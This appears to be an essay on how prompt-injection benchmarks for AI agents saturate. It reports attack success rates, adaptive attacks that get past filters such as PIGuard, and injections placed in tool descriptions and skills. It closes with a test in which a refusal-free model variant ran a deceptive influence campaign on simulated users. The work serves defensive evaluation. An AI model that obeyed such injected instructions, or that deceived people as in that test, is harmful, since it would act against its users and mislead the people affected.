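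The tasks themselves are still useful. Ma and colleagues tested the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and found that the stock attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases with no defense and 0.0% with the filter PIGuard. That perfect score was misleading, because an attacker who revised the text raised the ASR with PIGuard to 8.2%, and to 13.2% on the banking tasks. Both rates are higher than the stock attack's with no defense. PIGuard also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

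Developers have started to replace the attacks and keep the tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an on-device model, describes a version of AgentDojo that keeps the usual 949 cases but has Claude Opus 4.6 revise each attack up to six times. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) uses 27 of AgentDojo's goals but aims its attacks at the agent's planning stage. With no defense in place, these attacks succeeded in 50.7% of runs on GPT-5.5.

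Agent Security Bench's ASRs never reached zero, but its high ASRs weren't a sign of a better test. A software fault inflated them, and *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that adding threatening words to tool names also changed the benchmark's ASR substantially, even though the threat was the same. On AgentDojo, adding such words to a tool that the attack didn't need changed the ASR by only 0.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.00 to 2.76).

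### Saturation inside the laboratories

OpenAI has also retired two of its own prompt-injection evaluations, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. On a newer internal test of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. On a related test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, it reached 99.99%.

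The improvement was smaller on the Gray Swan attacks. Astra's ASR over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a threefold reduction, while the failure rate on the internal test of hidden instructions fell by a factor of 18. The two tests count attempts differently, but the repeated attempts don't fully explain Astra's 8.5% rate. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as on the internal test, only 3% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts.

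One possible reason for the difference is that the internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. A model trained against GPT-Red may resist its attacks better than attacks from other sources. The two tests also contain different scenarios, so we can't tell from the figures how much this matters.

OpenAI also ran GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. So even a test with human attackers can greatly underestimate what a better attacker could do.

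Gray Swan's benchmarks have changed quickly too. The Decoder reported in 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate on Gray Swan's ART benchmark of 0.1% after one attempt and close to zero after 100. Two months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Adding new attacks can help a test find weaknesses again, but it also makes new models harder to compare with old ones.

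### Checking the criteria against the record

Some of the low scores turned out to be misleading. Four criteria for judging a suite might have revealed this earlier: surface coverage, the variety of attack techniques, a mutation score, and the uncovered rate, which is the share of new unsafe cases that rules built from the old ones fail to prevent. A criterion is useful only if filling the gap it identifies should expose the weakness that later attacks found.

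In the table, "measured" means that researchers tried the relevant change and observed the result. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from how the suite or defense works, or seems likely. Nobody calculated any of these criteria in advance to predict which scores would fall.

| Misleading low score | Surface coverage | Technique variety | Mutation score | Uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
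| Sanitizer and PromptArmor on AgentDojo | No, inferred | Yes, measured | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash on AgentDojo's tool outputs | Yes, measured | Unknown | Yes, inferred | Only with the right new attacks, inferred |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on browser attacks | Yes, measured | No, measured | Unknown | No, inferred |
| The enforcement defense on Grok-4 | No, inferred | No, measured | Unknown | Yes, inferred |

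The best evidence that benchmarks need to cover more than one attack surface comes from Sakib and colleagues. When they moved the same text from tool outputs to tool descriptions, two models that had appeared safe failed. Saban's browser results fit this pattern. None of the 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, but on a related benchmark for coding agents, attacks planted in skills (reusable instructions that an agent loads) succeeded up to 100% of the time. This comparison is less clean because the tasks changed along with the surface. Still, a designer who listed the places where these models read untrusted content would have seen that the browser suite omitted skills.

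Surface coverage wouldn't have revealed why the Sanitizer failed, since the stronger attacks also arrived in tool outputs. Attacks placed in tool descriptions might have succeeded, but only because the Sanitizer doesn't read them. Its developers assume that the tools are trustworthy apart from the data they return, so their claim doesn't cover these attacks.

AgentDojo's usual results come from one attack text, but a handful of disguised texts written in advance got past both the Sanitizer and PromptArmor. Counting the benchmark's attack techniques would have pointed directly to the missing cases.

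Checking the benchmark against a list of known attack techniques would have been falsely reassuring for CUA-Handcrafted, which has 56 attack templates in eight families. Saban argues that the high attack success rates in earlier papers came mostly from text that an automated attacker had optimized, and much less from the type of attack. If so, a benchmark can include every known technique and still contain only weak examples of each. A list also can't include techniques that nobody has discovered. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

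**Mutation score.** For the first two rows, the answer follows from the suite's design. A filter that recognizes only the stock text would survive every AgentDojo case, and so would one that ignores tool descriptions. Each surviving mutant would have revealed a gap that later attacks exploited. But AgentDojo could have scored high on a set of mutants that only skipped certain tools, so the result depends on someone thinking of the right fault.

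Mutation scores could also reveal saturation directly. Suppose a mutant leaves 100 cases unprotected, and the suite kills it if at least five attacks succeed. The chance of killing it depends on how often the agent falls for those attacks with no defense:

| ASR without a defense | Chance of killing the mutant |
|---|---|
| 57.7% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

This illustration assumes that the cases are independent. As models improve, an unchanged suite detects fewer faults in the defenses around them. A designer would notice this by recalculating the mutation score with each new model, but not by tracking the ASR, which would keep improving.

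AgentDojo's uncovered rate would be high, because a single rule that deletes the stock text would let other wordings through. The method doesn't work on CUA-Handcrafted because no attacks succeed against the undefended agent, which leaves the auditor with nothing to build rules from. That is a reason to distrust the suite as a test of defenses, but running the undefended agent would reveal the same problem with much less work.

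The Grok-4 case shows why new tasks and goals matter as well as new attack texts. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* used the same families of attack on its own tasks and on AgentDojo's. With the paper's enforcement defense, the ASR on Grok-4 was 0.9% on the paper's tasks and 47.3% on AgentDojo's. The combined ASR on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku was 2.5% on AgentDojo's tasks with the same defense. The paper treats the Grok-4 result as an anomaly, and it may have a technical cause, but a developer who had tested only the paper's tasks would have had no reason to investigate.

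None of the four criteria would have revealed the fault in Agent Security Bench. It includes attacks through more surfaces than AgentDojo or InjecAgent, so it would have rated higher on surface coverage. Only direct tests of the benchmark's software, such as scripts with known results, would have revealed the fault.

### How far to trust this comparison

The main weakness of this comparison is hindsight. Anyone who has read about a failure can easily name a mutant that would have predicted it. A designer in 2024 might have planted ten other faults, achieved a perfect mutation score and concluded that AgentDojo was adequate. The measured results for surfaces and techniques are more convincing because they don't depend on imagining what a designer would have done.

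The table also includes only low scores that later attacks overturned. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks on CaMeL did no better than static ones, yet AgentDojo would fail all the same criteria when used to test CaMeL. Because the criteria apply to the suite, they can show that a low score is poor evidence but can't predict which defenses will fail. The table's four examples, two of them from AgentDojo, are far too few to estimate how often a low adequacy score precedes a reversal. For that, researchers would need to record the criteria for many suites and defenses before anyone tried stronger attacks.

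Models and defenses have also changed together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports prompt-injection tests that include a classifier, which can block a request and send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A low attack success rate could come from the new model, the classifier or the older model. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attacks and then tested it with safeguards. Without separate results for each part, nobody can tell which change saturated a benchmark, or whether the benchmark would still be useful for testing one part alone.

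### Solved or exhausted

Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation isn't always bad. If a benchmark is a valid test of a well-defined task, scores near the limit can mean that models have mastered the task. The recorded result is the same, however, whether a suite of payment requests reaches an ASR of zero because every defense now correctly blocks unauthorized payees or because every defense recognizes the same sentence.

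A clean result, like a failed search for attacks, is strong evidence of security only if the suite would probably have revealed a weakness had one existed. An attack success rate of zero doesn't show how likely that was, so evaluators have to estimate it in other ways, such as by planting faults or running stronger attacks.

Both explanations can be partly true. The new class of attack that GPT-Red found succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, down from more than 95% on GPT-5.1. Astra did much better than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks, and about 6,000 public attempts on the email assistant that Willison discusses all failed. These real improvements make old benchmarks easier to pass. But Astra still failed on some of Gray Swan's attacks after OpenAI's older tests were saturated.

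The same system card includes a different kind of saturated test, which measured whether a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals could run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media. The model's median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, high enough to suggest a more serious level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and the targets were simulated users. Developers should be at least as cautious when a saturated test suggests that their product is safe.
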